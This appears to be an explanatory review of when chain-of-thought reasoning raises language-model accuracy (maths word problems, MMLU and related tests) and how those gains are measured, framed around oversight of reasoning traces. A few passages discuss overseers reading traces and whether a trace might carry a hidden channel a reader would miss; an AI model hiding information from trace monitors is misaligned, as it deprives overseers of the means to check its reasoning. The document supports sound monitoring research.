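# Which tasks chain-of-thought reasoning improves, and why that matters for monitoring reasoning traces

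## What a reasoning trace is and how its accuracy gain is measured

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a language model writes between reading a question and giving its final answer. Writing one makes models far more accurate on some tasks and barely changes their accuracy on others. Researchers first cared about this difference because they wanted better answers. It now also matters for oversight, because developers read traces to check what their models are doing, and a trace the model didn't need is weaker evidence of how it reached its answer.

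### Tokens and forward passes

Language models read and write text as tokens, each a short word or a fragment of a longer one. To produce the next token, a model runs all the text so far through a fixed number of layers. This run, called a forward pass, gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and starts another pass.

A model has the same number of layers however hard the question is. If it must answer immediately, it has one pass to compute the first token of its answer, whether the question is a single sum or a seven-step word problem. A long answer adds a few more passes, one per token, but the model cannot change the digits it has already written. If the model writes 300 tokens of working first, it runs 300 more passes, and each can use the tokens produced by the earlier ones.

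*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) described this limit and proposed letting the model write intermediate results into a "scratchpad". To add 29 and 57, the model writes that 9 plus 7 gives 6 with 1 carried, then that 2 plus 5 plus the carried 1 makes 8, and then 86. Each step needs only a one-digit sum and the carry written on the line above. The model can also use more computation on a harder problem by writing more. And because it has to write each intermediate result as a definite token, small errors should be less likely to build up.

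### From scratchpads to reasoning models

The first scratchpads, in which a model writes out its working, required training. Nye and colleagues trained existing models further on sums of up to eight digits, with the working included, then tested them on sums of nine and ten digits. Models trained on answers alone failed completely on the longer sums, while the accuracy of models using a scratchpad rose steadily with model size. On polynomials, a scratchpad raised a trained model's accuracy from 31.8% to 50.7%. Scratchpads could also lower accuracy. With only 374 Python problems to learn from, a model that predicted each program's output directly got 10% right, and one that first wrote out the program's execution line by line got 5%.

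Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, dropped the training and changed only the prompt. A standard prompt at the time contained a few questions with only their answers, followed by the new question. Theirs contained eight word problems with the steps written out before each answer. Large enough models followed the pattern and did strikingly well on maths. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" was enough to draw out a trace without any worked examples.

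Reasoning models write long traces without being asked to. OpenAI's o1-preview brought them to wide attention in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems with checkable answers and earns a reward when its final answer is right, and training makes the kinds of trace that led to rewards more likely. Many current models let users turn this "thinking" on or off, or adjust how much of it the model does.

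A researcher can therefore obtain a trace with worked examples, with a bare instruction, or from a model with this training. In each case, the researcher compares the result with a direct answer, which the model gives without first writing a trace. This comparison rarely isolates the effect of the trace. A step-by-step prompt changes both the instruction and the text the model generates, as *Post-Reasoning* (2026) points out, so some of the gain may come from the instruction. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) notes that a reasoning model's thinking switch also changes the template or system prompt around the question.

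Comparing a developer's "thinking" model with its ordinary version is an even worse way to measure the effect of a trace. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives scores for two versions of Qwen3-235B, a model from Alibaba. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the Thinking version scored 92.3% and the ordinary version 70.3%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the Thinking version scored 47.0% and the ordinary version 54.3%. The two versions were trained differently, so neither gap isolates the effect of the trace.

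### The accuracy gain, question by question

The accuracy gain is accuracy with a trace minus accuracy with a direct answer, for the same model on the same questions, in percentage points. Because the questions are the same, each one falls into a pair of results. Call a question *fixed* if the model gets it wrong directly and right with a trace, and *broken* if the reverse happens. With F fixed questions, B broken ones and N in all,

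$$\text{gain} = \text{Acc}_{\text{trace}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{direct}} = \frac{F - B}{N}.$$

Questions with the same result both ways cancel out. Take an invented test of 200 questions:

| | Right with a trace | Wrong with a trace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right with a direct answer** | 120 | 24 (broken) | 144 |
| **Wrong with a direct answer** | 34 (fixed) | 22 | 56 |
| **Total** | 154 | 46 | 200 |

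Direct accuracy is 144/200, or 72%, and accuracy with a trace is 154/200, or 77%. With a trace, 34 wrong answers became right and 24 right answers became wrong, so the gain is (34 − 24)/200, or 5 points. This net figure doesn't show that 58 of the 200 results, or 29%, changed.

A model that fixed ten questions and broke none would also gain 5 points, but that would be much stronger evidence of a real improvement. McNemar's test measures the strength of this evidence. It discards the questions with matching results and calculates how often a fair coin would split the rest at least as unevenly, as *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains for a different pair of methods. The probability is about 0.24 for 34 against 24, so chance could easily account for that split, and about 0.002 for ten against none.

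Real results can look like the invented table. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) compared a reasoning condition with the same model's direct condition on 1,140 questions from MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in many subjects. One model gained 2.28 points, with 98 questions fixed and 72 broken. Another gained only 0.96 points (p = 0.439), even though 167 results changed, with 89 questions fixed and 78 broken. Not all of these changes should be attributed to the trace, because where the software picks tokens partly at random, a second direct run would change some answers too.

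### Ceilings, guessing and misread answers

A model that answers 96% of questions correctly without a reasoning trace can gain at most 4 points from one, however useful the trace is. This ceiling is a practical problem when current models are measured on older tests. In *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 94.4% on MMLU's science and mathematics questions with its thinking mode off. A small gain over that score could mean that the trace does little, or only that the test has too few hard questions to show a larger gain.

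Guessing compresses the gain from the other end. Suppose a model works out a share k of the answers and guesses evenly among m options for the rest. Its accuracy is then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{m}.$$

If a trace raises k by 20 points, the measured gain is 15 points with four options and only 10 on yes/no questions. Where the answer is a free number and a lucky guess is next to impossible, all 20 points show. Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, ran into this on StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions require the model to combine several facts. Their small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B Thinking, scored 56% without a trace and 78% with one. If one takes the guessing formula at face value, the share it worked out rose from 12% to 56%, twice the apparent gain of 22 points. (The sample was only 50 questions, and real models do not guess evenly, so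 the corrected figure is an illustration.)

Then a program has to find the answer in the output, which is harder than it sounds. Kojima and colleagues used a second prompt for this, a phrase that led the model to state its final answer, and they tried two versions. The gain turned out to depend heavily on the phrase. These are their scores for OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a 2022 model:

| Task | Phrase that led to the answer | Direct | With a trace | Gain |
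|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | Fitted to the answer format | 12.7% | 54.8% | +42.1 |
| StrategyQA | "The answer is" | 54.3% | 52.3% | −2.0 |
| Coin Flip | Fitted to the answer format | 12.8% | 91.4% | +78.6 |
| Coin Flip | "The answer is" | 53.8% | 87.8% | +34.0 |

In Coin Flip, the model must say whether a coin is still heads up after each of several people either flips it or doesn't. Coin Flip and StrategyQA questions each have two possible answers, so blind guessing should score around 50%, and a score of 13% for direct answers is a sign that the model's output was not in a usable form. That failure accounts for the whole gain on StrategyQA, but on Coin Flip there is a large gain with either phrase.

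The same fault can hide a gain. When Nye and colleagues had a model trace small programs from a few examples, the model kept the program's own variable name on the last line, where the scoring rule expected the word "output". Accuracy was roughly zero under the original rule and 26.5% after they changed it, compared with 11% for direct prediction. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) guarded against this by fitting the answer-reading program to each model and dataset and checking how often it failed.

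### When the direct answer is not direct

Sprague and colleagues define a direct answer as a response that contains only the answer, and they checked that answers came early in the output. Getting a direct answer has become the hardest condition to meet with reasoning models, because many of them keep reasoning when researchers ask them not to.

In an ICML 2026 study, Singh and colleagues gave 500 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K test to two versions of Qwen3-4B. They told the models to write exactly one line containing the numerical answer, with no reasoning, explanations or equations. The Instruct version, which Alibaba tuned to follow instructions, wrote 24 tokens on average. The Thinking version wrote an average of 575, with a median of 490.5, and the true average may be higher because outputs were cut off at 1,024 tokens. Singh and colleagues call the condition "not a clean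 answer-only baseline" for the Thinking version. Subtracting its accuracy in this condition from its accuracy with a trace would compare two conditions in which the model reasons, so the measured gain would probably be near zero.

This happened because the Thinking version's chat template opens a reasoning block whatever the prompt says. For their main analysis, Singh and colleagues closed the block themselves. They added a short fake thought to the model's output, to the effect that it had finished thinking, followed by the marker that ends the block. The model's direct answers then had a median length of 6 tokens.

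Models can still write out their reasoning when thinking is turned off. Lei and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash, and used GPT-5.5 to classify whether the text before each answer contained a step of inference. Five human annotators agreed with its classifications 98.8% of the time on average. With thinking off or at its minimum, GPT-5.5 found inference in 5% of responses to yes/no questions, 46% of responses to multiple-choice questions and 99.7% of responses to open-ended maths problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 94.4% on science and mathematics questions with thinking off, but 83.5% of a sample of those responses contained visible reasoning, so most of that score does not reflect direct answers.

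When a model reasons in the supposedly direct condition, its score there rises and the measured gain shrinks, most of all on open-ended maths. This unevenness is worse than a uniform error because a study that relies only on the thinking switch could find similar gains on maths and yes/no questions even when the true gains are very different.

Stricter methods bring their own trouble. When Lei and colleagues told models to answer without any reasoning, mean accuracy on the maths problems fell by about 15 points, and 62% of responses still contained inference. They then started the answer for the model, with the words "The answer is" and an open box for the result. For the four models they tested this way, accuracy with thinking off and accuracy with the forced opening were:

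| Question type | Thinking off | Forced opening | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 83.9% | 74.7% | 9.2 |
| Multiple choice | 77.7% | 59.9% | 17.8 |
| Open-ended maths | 83.8% | 32.8% | 51.0 |

Some of what the last column shows is surely the value of the missing reasoning, but some may come from the forced opening itself. These models are not used to starting that way, and some left the box empty or reasoned inside it, while the scoring counted only what was in the first box. So the thinking switch tends to understate the gain, and the forced opening may overstate it. Reporting both gives a more accurate picture than either number alone, and there is some reason to doubt a study that does not say how long its direct answers were.

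Someone who monitors traces needs to know which tasks show a large gain, and whether the gain comes from the content of the written steps, the extra forward passes, or just the wording of the prompt. It is harder to judge what an overseer can reasonably infer from a gain, including whether it makes sense to search the trace for a hidden channel, which is information that the model uses but a reader of the plain meaning would miss.

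## Maths word problems: accuracy with and without written steps

Chain-of-thought reasoning produces its largest and best documented accuracy gains on maths word problems. These problems are well suited to comparing accuracy with and without written steps, because most need several calculations in a row and the answer is usually a number that is hard to guess without options to choose from. Many studies use GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues had people write for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). About 1,000 of the problems are set aside for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all.

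### One problem answered both ways

In one GSM8K problem, a farmer called Mrs Lim got 68 gallons of milk yesterday morning and 82 in the evening. This morning she got 18 gallons fewer than yesterday morning. She then sold some of the milk at $3.50 a gallon and has 24 gallons left. How much did she earn? The written steps are:

1. 68 − 18 = 50 gallons this morning
2. 68 + 82 + 50 = 200 gallons in total
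3. 200 − 24 = 176 gallons sold
4. 176 × $3.50 = $616

To answer with only the number 616, the model has to work out 50, 200 and 176, none of which appears in the question, and then multiply, all in the few forward passes that produce the answer. A model that writes out the steps does four small calculations, one per line. For the third, it needs only the 200 from the line above and the 24 from the question.

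Some of the reference answers are wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems have serious errors, and one of the three sample problems in their paper seems to be among them. Six people at a party drink 22 of 36 sodas (9 + 8 + 5), which leaves 14, but the printed solution includes an extra 3 in the sum and gives 11. Even a perfect solver would therefore score slightly under 100%.

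Cobbe and colleagues also made an early comparison of the two ways of answering. A version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, a common measure of its size) solved 20.6% of the test problems when they trained it on full solutions, and 5.2% when they trained it to give only the final answer. Some of this difference may come from a calculator, which the models could call by writing a calculation in a special format. A model that wrote only the answer probably had no occasion to use it.

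### Worked examples in the prompt

Wei and colleagues changed only the prompt. They tested GPT-3 and Codex from OpenAI, and LaMDA, PaLM and UL2 from Google, in sizes from 350 million to 540 billion parameters. They used the same eight worked examples on every test except AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions with five options each. For AQuA, they used four examples from its training set.

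The table shows the percent accuracy of the largest models tested, first with direct answers and then with a trace. SVAMP and MAWPS are collections of mostly shorter word problems.

| Model (2022) | GSM8K | SVAMP | MAWPS | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5 → 14.3 | 29.5 → 37.5 | 43.2 → 57.9 | 25.5 → 20.6 |
| GPT-3 175B | 15.6 → 46.9 | 65.7 → 68.9 | 72.7 → 87.1 | 24.8 → 35.8 |
| Codex | 19.7 → 63.1 | 69.9 → 76.4 | 78.7 → 92.6 | 29.5 → 45.3 |
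| PaLM 540B | 17.9 → 56.9 | 69.4 → 79.0 | 79.2 → 93.3 | 25.2 → 35.8 |

For three of the four models, writing out steps raised accuracy by more than 30 points on GSM8K and by less than 10 on SVAMP. On AQuA, direct answers scored barely above the 20% expected from guessing, and LaMDA's accuracy fell to about 20% when it wrote out its steps.

Almost all of PaLM 540B's gain in the MAWPS column comes from problems that need several steps. The MAWPS score is the plain average of four parts, three of which need only one or two steps. On the one-step part, SingleOp, PaLM scored 94.1% with or without a trace. With a trace, it lost 2 points on AddSub and gained about 6 on SingleEq. On MultiArith, whose problems need several steps, its score rose from 42.2% to 94.7%, which accounts for about 13 of the 14 points it gained on MAWPS as a whole.

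The wording of the examples mattered less than having steps in them. LaMDA 137B scored 14.3% on GSM8K with the original examples, 15.5% and 17.6% with steps that two other members of the team wrote for the same questions, and 11.1% with a deliberately terse version. All four scores were well above the 6.5% for direct answers.

Small models gained nothing from the same examples, and most did slightly worse. Wei and colleagues report that GPT-3 6.7B fell from 4.0% to 2.4% on GSM8K and PaLM 8B fell from 4.9% to 4.1%, while PaLM 62B rose from 9.6% to 29.9%. The small models wrote fluent traces that made no sense, or repeated themselves and never reached an answer. Some set up the right calculations but got the arithmetic wrong. When a program redid the arithmetic in the traces of UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters, its MAWPS score rose from 19.1% to 42.7%. The same correction added only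 0.2 points for PaLM 540B.

Wei and colleagues concluded that a model needs roughly 100 billion parameters before writing out steps helps, though PaLM 62B had already gained 20 points. This threshold only describes what the models of 2022 could do when prompted. Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model on full solutions, and it did much better with steps than without.

### The instruction on its own

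The prompts of Wei and colleagues combined worked examples with written steps. Kojima and colleagues tested written steps without the examples, using the bare instruction. On GSM8K, it raised the accuracy of PaLM 540B from 12.5% to 43.0%, and that of text-davinci-002, the same GPT-3 model that Wei and colleagues used, from 10.4% to 40.7%. On MultiArith, text-davinci-002 rose 61 points to 78.7%. Unlike the gain on StrategyQA, these gains hardly depended on the phrase used to prompt for the final answer. When that phrase was "The answer is", text-davinci-002's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 12.5% to 40.5%. On the easier sets SingleEq and AddSub, the changes ranged from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 3.4.

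On MultiArith, written steps improved text-davinci-002's accuracy more than examples did. Eight examples without steps raised accuracy from 17.7% to 33.8%. An instruction to think step by step, with no examples, raised it to 78.7%, and eight examples with steps raised it to 93.0%.

Kojima and colleagues also tried 16 different phrases on MultiArith, partly to test whether any extra text would raise accuracy. The bare question gave 17.7%, and "Abrakadabra!" and "Don't think. Just feel." gave similar results, at 15.5% and 18.8%. The nine phrases that encouraged reasoning all helped, with accuracy ranging from 45.7% to 78.7%. Changing the prompt therefore isn't enough by itself to raise accuracy, although this test cannot fully separate the effect of a good instruction from the effect of the trace it produces.

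### Three attempts to find the active ingredient

Comparing accuracy with and without a trace shows that writing steps helps, but it can't show why, because a trace changes several things at once. It may state the equation to solve, it gives the model more forward passes, and it puts relevant text in front of the answer. Wei and colleagues tried to separate these with three ablations, which are experiments that keep one part of a method and drop the rest. In each, they changed what the worked examples contained, and the model copied the new pattern. These are the scores for LaMDA 137B:

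| Pattern in the worked examples | GSM8K | SVAMP | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 29.5% | 43.2% |
| Full steps, then answer | 14.3% | 36.7% | 57.9% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4% | 35.1% | 50.1% |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4% | 28.0% | 41.3% |
| Answer, then full steps | 6.1% | 30.7% | 43.6% |

The equation test was meant to rule out that a trace helps only by turning the question into an equation. It did so on GSM8K, where the equation alone gave no gain. On SVAMP, however, the equation alone gave 5.6 of the 7.2 points that full steps added, and on MAWPS it gave a little under half of the gain. Much of the benefit on short problems may therefore come from writing the equation down.

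Wei and colleagues think that GSM8K questions are too hard to translate into an equation in one step. In their example, a ping-pong player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the second 20. LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 and answered 6. The equation is wrong because it applies the 25% to the 20 minutes instead of the 4 points. It happens to equal 9, the correct total, so LaMDA also made an arithmetic error. A model that writes an equation and then immediately gives the result has to do all the arithmetic without intermediate steps, so the test doesn't show whether the translation or the arithmetic was the problem.

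The dots were a test of whether extra computation alone could explain the gain. The model wrote as many dots as there were characters in the equation, which gave it more forward passes but no useful text. It scored the same as or slightly below direct answers, so extra passes alone are unlikely to explain the gain for these models. This evidence is limited because an equation is much shorter than a full trace, so the dots did not provide as many passes as a real trace does. The models also had not been trained to use dots, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has since found that recent models can use such filler tokens.

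In the third test, the model gave its answer before its reasoning, and accuracy fell to about the level of direct answers. Wei and colleagues ran this test to find out whether worked reasoning merely helps the model access what it learned in training. If reading the eight worked solutions in the prompt were enough to do that, the order should not have mattered. The result shows that the steps have to come before the answer to improve accuracy. But the text the model writes before answering might still work by helping it use what it learned in training, whether or not each step follows from the last.

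Of the patterns tested, only writing full steps before the answer improved LaMDA's accuracy on GSM8K. This is consistent with the model using each intermediate result to compute the next. Testing this directly would require changing the intermediate results and seeing whether the answer changes too.

### Why longer problems gain more

If the gains come from intermediate results, problems with more of them should show larger gains. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested this on three open models from 2024, using 800 problems from GSM8K and 800 from MATH, a harder set that draws on school competitions. The models had at most 32 tokens on GSM8K and 64 on MATH to answer directly, and 2,048 to answer with a trace. The table groups the results for Qwen-2.5-32B by number of steps, which Kurtulush estimated by counting calculator operations in the GSM8K solutions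 and equations for MATH.

| Steps | GSM8K direct | GSM8K with a trace | Gain | MATH direct | MATH with a trace | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 97.9% | +43.7 | 45.5% | 88.3% | +42.8 |
| 2–3 | 53.8% | 94.8% | +41.0 | 31.0% | 88.4% | +57.4 |
| 4–6 | 18.0% | 91.5% | +73.5 | 21.7% | 85.1% | +63.4 |
| 7 or more | 7.1% | 92.9% | +85.8 | 15.4% | 82.7% | +67.3 |

Accuracy with a trace hardly changes as problems get longer, while direct accuracy falls sharply. The last GSM8K row covers only 14 problems, so 7.1% is a single right answer. The step counts are also rough. GSM8K problems are supposed to take at least two steps, but 48 fall in the first row. Longer problems may also be harder in other ways. But the pattern is the same on both tests, and the drop in direct accuracy is too large for these limitations to explain easily.

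A simple model makes the reason clearer. Suppose a problem needs s steps, and a model that writes them out gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If d(s) is its accuracy with a direct answer, then

$$\text{gain}(s) = p^{s} - d(s).$$

An accuracy of 91.5% on problems of about five steps corresponds to a p of about 0.98. With p that high, the first term falls slowly, by less than 2 points for each added step. The second term falls much faster, because the model has to fit the whole chain of sums into a few forward passes. The gain is the distance between the two, so it widens. It would not widen forever. At 100 steps, a model with p = 0.98 would get only about 13% right even with a trace. (Real steps aren't independent, and reasoning models often catch their own mistakes, so they can do better than this.)

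The same formula explains why a small gain can have two opposite causes. A weak model that gets each step right 60% of the time will finish a five-step problem correctly only 8% of the time, so a trace adds little to its direct score, which is also near zero. GPT-3 6.7B was in roughly this position on GSM8K. A strong model can solve the whole problem at once, so a trace adds nothing, as with PaLM 540B on one-step problems. The gain is largest for a model that is reliable at single steps but can't chain them internally. The two kinds of small gain have very different implications for an overseer, who needs the accuracies themselves, not just the difference between them, to tell which kind it is.

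Kurtulush's overall scores show where more recent small models fall on this curve:

| Model (2024) | GSM8K direct | GSM8K with a trace | MATH direct | MATH with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.8% | 73.6% | 4.7% | 63.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23.1% | 91.1% | 16.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 39.9% | 93.8% | 31.9% | 87.3% |

Writing out steps now raises a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on GSM8K by 68 points. In 2022 it lowered the accuracy of models that size, and the difference is probably that developers have since trained small models on a great deal of step-by-step reasoning. The larger Qwen model gains less, 54 points, because its accuracy without written steps is 17 points higher, while accuracy with them was already above 90% in the smaller model and had little room to rise.

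The direct scores may be too high for two reasons. A limit of 32 tokens leaves room for a short equation, so some answers may not have been fully direct. The models may also have seen GSM8K problems in training and remembered the answers. Kurtulush tested this by running the same models on GSM-Symbolic, which puts new names and numbers into GSM8K problems. The gains from written steps were still between 59.8 and 65.4 points, so memory doesn't account for the pattern. Memory may have helped a little, since Qwen-2.5-32B lost 9.5 points on the new versions when it answered directly and only 3.6 when it wrote a trace.

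### Harder problems and the frontier

Reasoning models show gains of a similar size on harder problems. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B and three smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. The problems came from MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, and from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. After each model wrote its reasoning trace, the researchers replaced the trace with filler text and made the model answer immediately.

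On MATH-500, this lowered the four models' accuracy by 52 to 60 points, to between 13% and 33%, with the largest model scoring highest. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on AIME 2024 and 69 on AIME 2025, and solved practically none of the problems without the content of its trace. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so these figures are rough, but the loss is clearly large.

On MATH-500, larger models gained about as much from a written trace as smaller ones, because their accuracy rose by similar amounts with and without one. On GSM8K, the Qwen models were already near maximum accuracy with a trace, so the gain shrank as their direct answers improved.

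These figures may overstate the gain because the test is unfamiliar to the model, as were the forced openings that Lei and colleagues used. A reasoning model has little practice at answering straight after a block of meaningless text, which could cause some of its failures. However, when He and colleagues removed the trace in four different ways, the results were within 11 points of each other, so the gain doesn't depend on one particular choice of filler.

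These are all open models of modest size, well behind the strongest systems of October 2026. Nobody seems to have published a direct-answer GSM8K score for those systems, so whether the test still shows a gain at the frontier can only be inferred. With a trace, frontier models should score close to the maximum that errors in the reference answers allow. Their performance without one can be guessed from their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5.5's at about 3 minutes without a trace, and a post read on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2025) puts Claude Opus 4.5's at 3.5 minutes on maths.

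The problem about Mrs Lim's milk would take most adults a minute or two. If that is typical of GSM8K, these models can probably answer well over half of the set without written steps. Writing out steps would still improve accuracy, but by less than the 54 points it added for Qwen-2.5-32B, and mostly on the longest problems. AIME problems take strong students many minutes each, so a large gain is still likely there. An overseer who reads a frontier model's trace on a GSM8K problem may well be reading steps the model didn't need, which is much less likely on an AIME problem.

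## Multiple-choice knowledge questions and the studies that pool many tasks

Written reasoning improves accuracy much less on multiple-choice knowledge questions than on maths word problems, and most of the improvement comes from questions that involve a calculation. However, some of the strongest recent models recall obscure facts noticeably better when they reason first.

### MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA

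*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a set of about 14,000 exam questions in 57 subjects, from history and law to physics. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023, and newer models barely improved on that over the following year. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced a harder version, with 12,032 questions in 14 broader subjects. Most of its questions have ten options instead of MMLU's four.

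GPQA is smaller and much harder. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as 448 four-option questions, written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry, that people should not be able to answer with a web search. People who have or are working towards a PhD in the relevant field get 65% right, while skilled people from other fields get 34%, even with more than half an hour online. Its Diamond subset has 198 questions that two experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

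All three tests mix questions that need a fact with questions that need a calculation. A chemistry question might be which element attracts electrons most strongly. The model only has to recall that it is fluorine, so there are no intermediate results to write down. Another question might be how acidic a mixture of two solutions is. To answer it, the model has to recall a formula, work out two or three quantities and combine them, much as it would in a word problem.

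Sprague and colleagues make this distinction using the idea of a symbolic problem, one that translates naturally into an agreed formal system, so that a program could solve it. An example is multiplying 12 by 4. Their example of a non-symbolic question asks where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. The answer is presumably a waterfall. Many questions fall between the two types.

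### Two versions of one test, two different gains

On MMLU, a trace often doesn't beat a direct answer, though Sprague and colleagues think that many readers of the research expect it to on nearly every reasoning problem. Wang and colleagues ran five models from 2024 on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and the table shows each model's accuracy with direct answers and then with a trace.

| Model | MMLU | Gain | MMLU-Pro | Gain |
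|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2 → 88.7% | +1.5 | 53.5 → 72.6% | +19.1 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.7 → 86.5% | −0.2 | 48.4 → 63.7% | +15.3 |
| Phi-3-medium | 78.0 → 79.4% | +1.4 | 47.5 → 55.7% | +8.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.6 → 62.7% | −3.9 | 31.5 → 35.4% | +3.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 66.0 → 62.4% | −3.6 | 27.0 → 33.7% | +6.7 |

The large gains in the last column come from MMLU-Pro, which Wang and colleagues designed to depend more on reasoning than MMLU does. They present these gains as evidence that they succeeded, so the column doesn't show that written reasoning helps this much on knowledge tests in general. They first discarded every MMLU question that more than four of eight small models got right, which removed 60% of the business questions and 57% of the history questions, but only 16% of the maths. They then added problems from a science and engineering website and from two collections of university-level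 problems, and these make up at least a third of the finished test. In engineering, 93% of the questions come from the website, and many need long derivations.

Having ten options explains little of the larger gain. By the guessing formula, an MMLU gain of 3.2 points would become about 3.8 with ten options, so most of the difference must come from the questions themselves.

### What 110 papers found

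The broadest evidence comes from Sprague and colleagues, who collected all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences, one on machine learning and two on language processing. Of these, 516 mentioned chain of thought at least twice, and 110 compared it with direct answers on the same model and dataset. Those papers contained 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets, which Sprague and colleagues sorted by task into 14 categories.

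Traces helped most on symbolic tasks, with an average gain of 14.2 percentage points, followed by maths with 12.3 and logical reasoning with 6.9. Average accuracy across these three categories rose from 45.5% to 56.9%. Across the other categories, it rose from 56.1% to 56.8%.

Some of the largest gains outside the top three categories came from tasks with a hidden calculation. In one navigation task, for instance, the model has to count steps to work out where someone ends up. In MMLU's Moral Scenarios section, the model must make two moral judgements and combine them to pick an option. A few of the gains came from tasks without a hidden calculation, including a test of whether a speaker is committed to a claim.

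Sprague and colleagues do not count a gain of 0.7 points as a success for written reasoning, because a trace uses far more computation than a direct answer. They suggest that a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of computation, for example by combining the direct answers to several prompts. *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (2025) reports that when Ma and colleagues limited tokens or waiting time, reasoning models did better if they skipped their thinking. Comparing the methods at equal computation matters more to people paying for the computation than to an overseer, who wants to know whether the model could have reached this answer without this trace.

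Researchers are more likely to publish a comparison when their method does better, which would inflate the pooled gains in every category. The true figure outside maths and logic may therefore be even smaller than 0.7 points, and the 12.3 points for maths is only a rough estimate. When a paper tried several prompts, Sprague and colleagues used the best one for each method, which is fair to both methods but mixes very different set-ups. They also left out models specially trained in step-by-step reasoning.

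### Fourteen models on twenty datasets

To avoid some of these problems, Sprague and colleagues ran their own tests on 14 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every model answered the same questions with similar prompts. The table gives the average accuracy across the models when the prompts contained no worked examples.

| Category | Tests include | Direct | With a trace | Gain |
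|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | GSM8K, MATH, GPQA | 22.6% | 50.2% | +27.6 |
| Symbolic | Formal logic, BIG-Bench Hard | 45.2% | 56.1% | +10.9 |
| Knowledge | MMLU, MMLU-Pro, ARC | 73.3% | 77.5% | +4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | Murder mysteries, law-school entrance tests | 58.3% | 60.3% | +2.0 |
| Commonsense | Everyday physical and social questions | 74.8% | 75.7% | +0.9 |

The 4.2-point gain for knowledge is an average of four quite different results. The mean gain was 10.3 points on MMLU-Pro and 3.2 on MMLU. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it was 2.5 for the hard part and 0.8 for the easy part.

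Even these modest gains may be too high, because the program that extracted the answers sometimes failed on direct responses. GPT-4o mini gained 10.7 points on the hard part of ARC, but the program found no answer in 10.0% of its direct responses and in none of its responses with a trace. If the responses without a readable answer were counted as wrong, they could explain nearly the whole gain. Qwen 2 72B gained 18.5 points on MMLU-Pro, where 12.2% of its direct responses were unreadable. Its gain fell to 10.9 points when the prompt included examples, which also show the model what an answer should look like.

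The GPQA results look wrong. All 14 models scored between 18% and 29%, with or without a trace, which is what guessing would produce. GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are stronger models. Something probably failed in the set-up, perhaps in the matching of letters to options, so this study gives no useful evidence on GPQA. The study also understates the maths gain because it counts GPQA as maths. The average gain on the other three maths sets is about 37 points.

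A category average can also depend heavily on the prompt. In one of the soft-reasoning tests, the model has to assign people to jobs based on a story about them. With no worked example in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B scored 65.2% with a trace and 66.8% without. With one example, it scored 89.2% with a trace and 63.6% without. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, adding the example changed the trace's effect from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 35.6. Sprague and colleagues call this test an exception and think the example makes a complicated final step clearer. On most of their other tests, adding examples did not change whether a trace helped. Still, this result shows that a near-zero gain can mean the prompt didn't make clear what the model should write.

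### The equals sign

Chain-of-thought reasoning gave small but fairly consistent gains on MMLU. To find out where the gains came from, Sprague and colleagues split the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. An equals sign usually indicates calculation.

Up to 95% of the total gain from chain-of-thought on MMLU came from questions with an equals sign. On the other questions, accuracy with a trace was almost identical to accuracy with direct answers. MMLU-Pro showed the same split. Subject names partly obscure this pattern, because many business questions are arithmetic problems about money.

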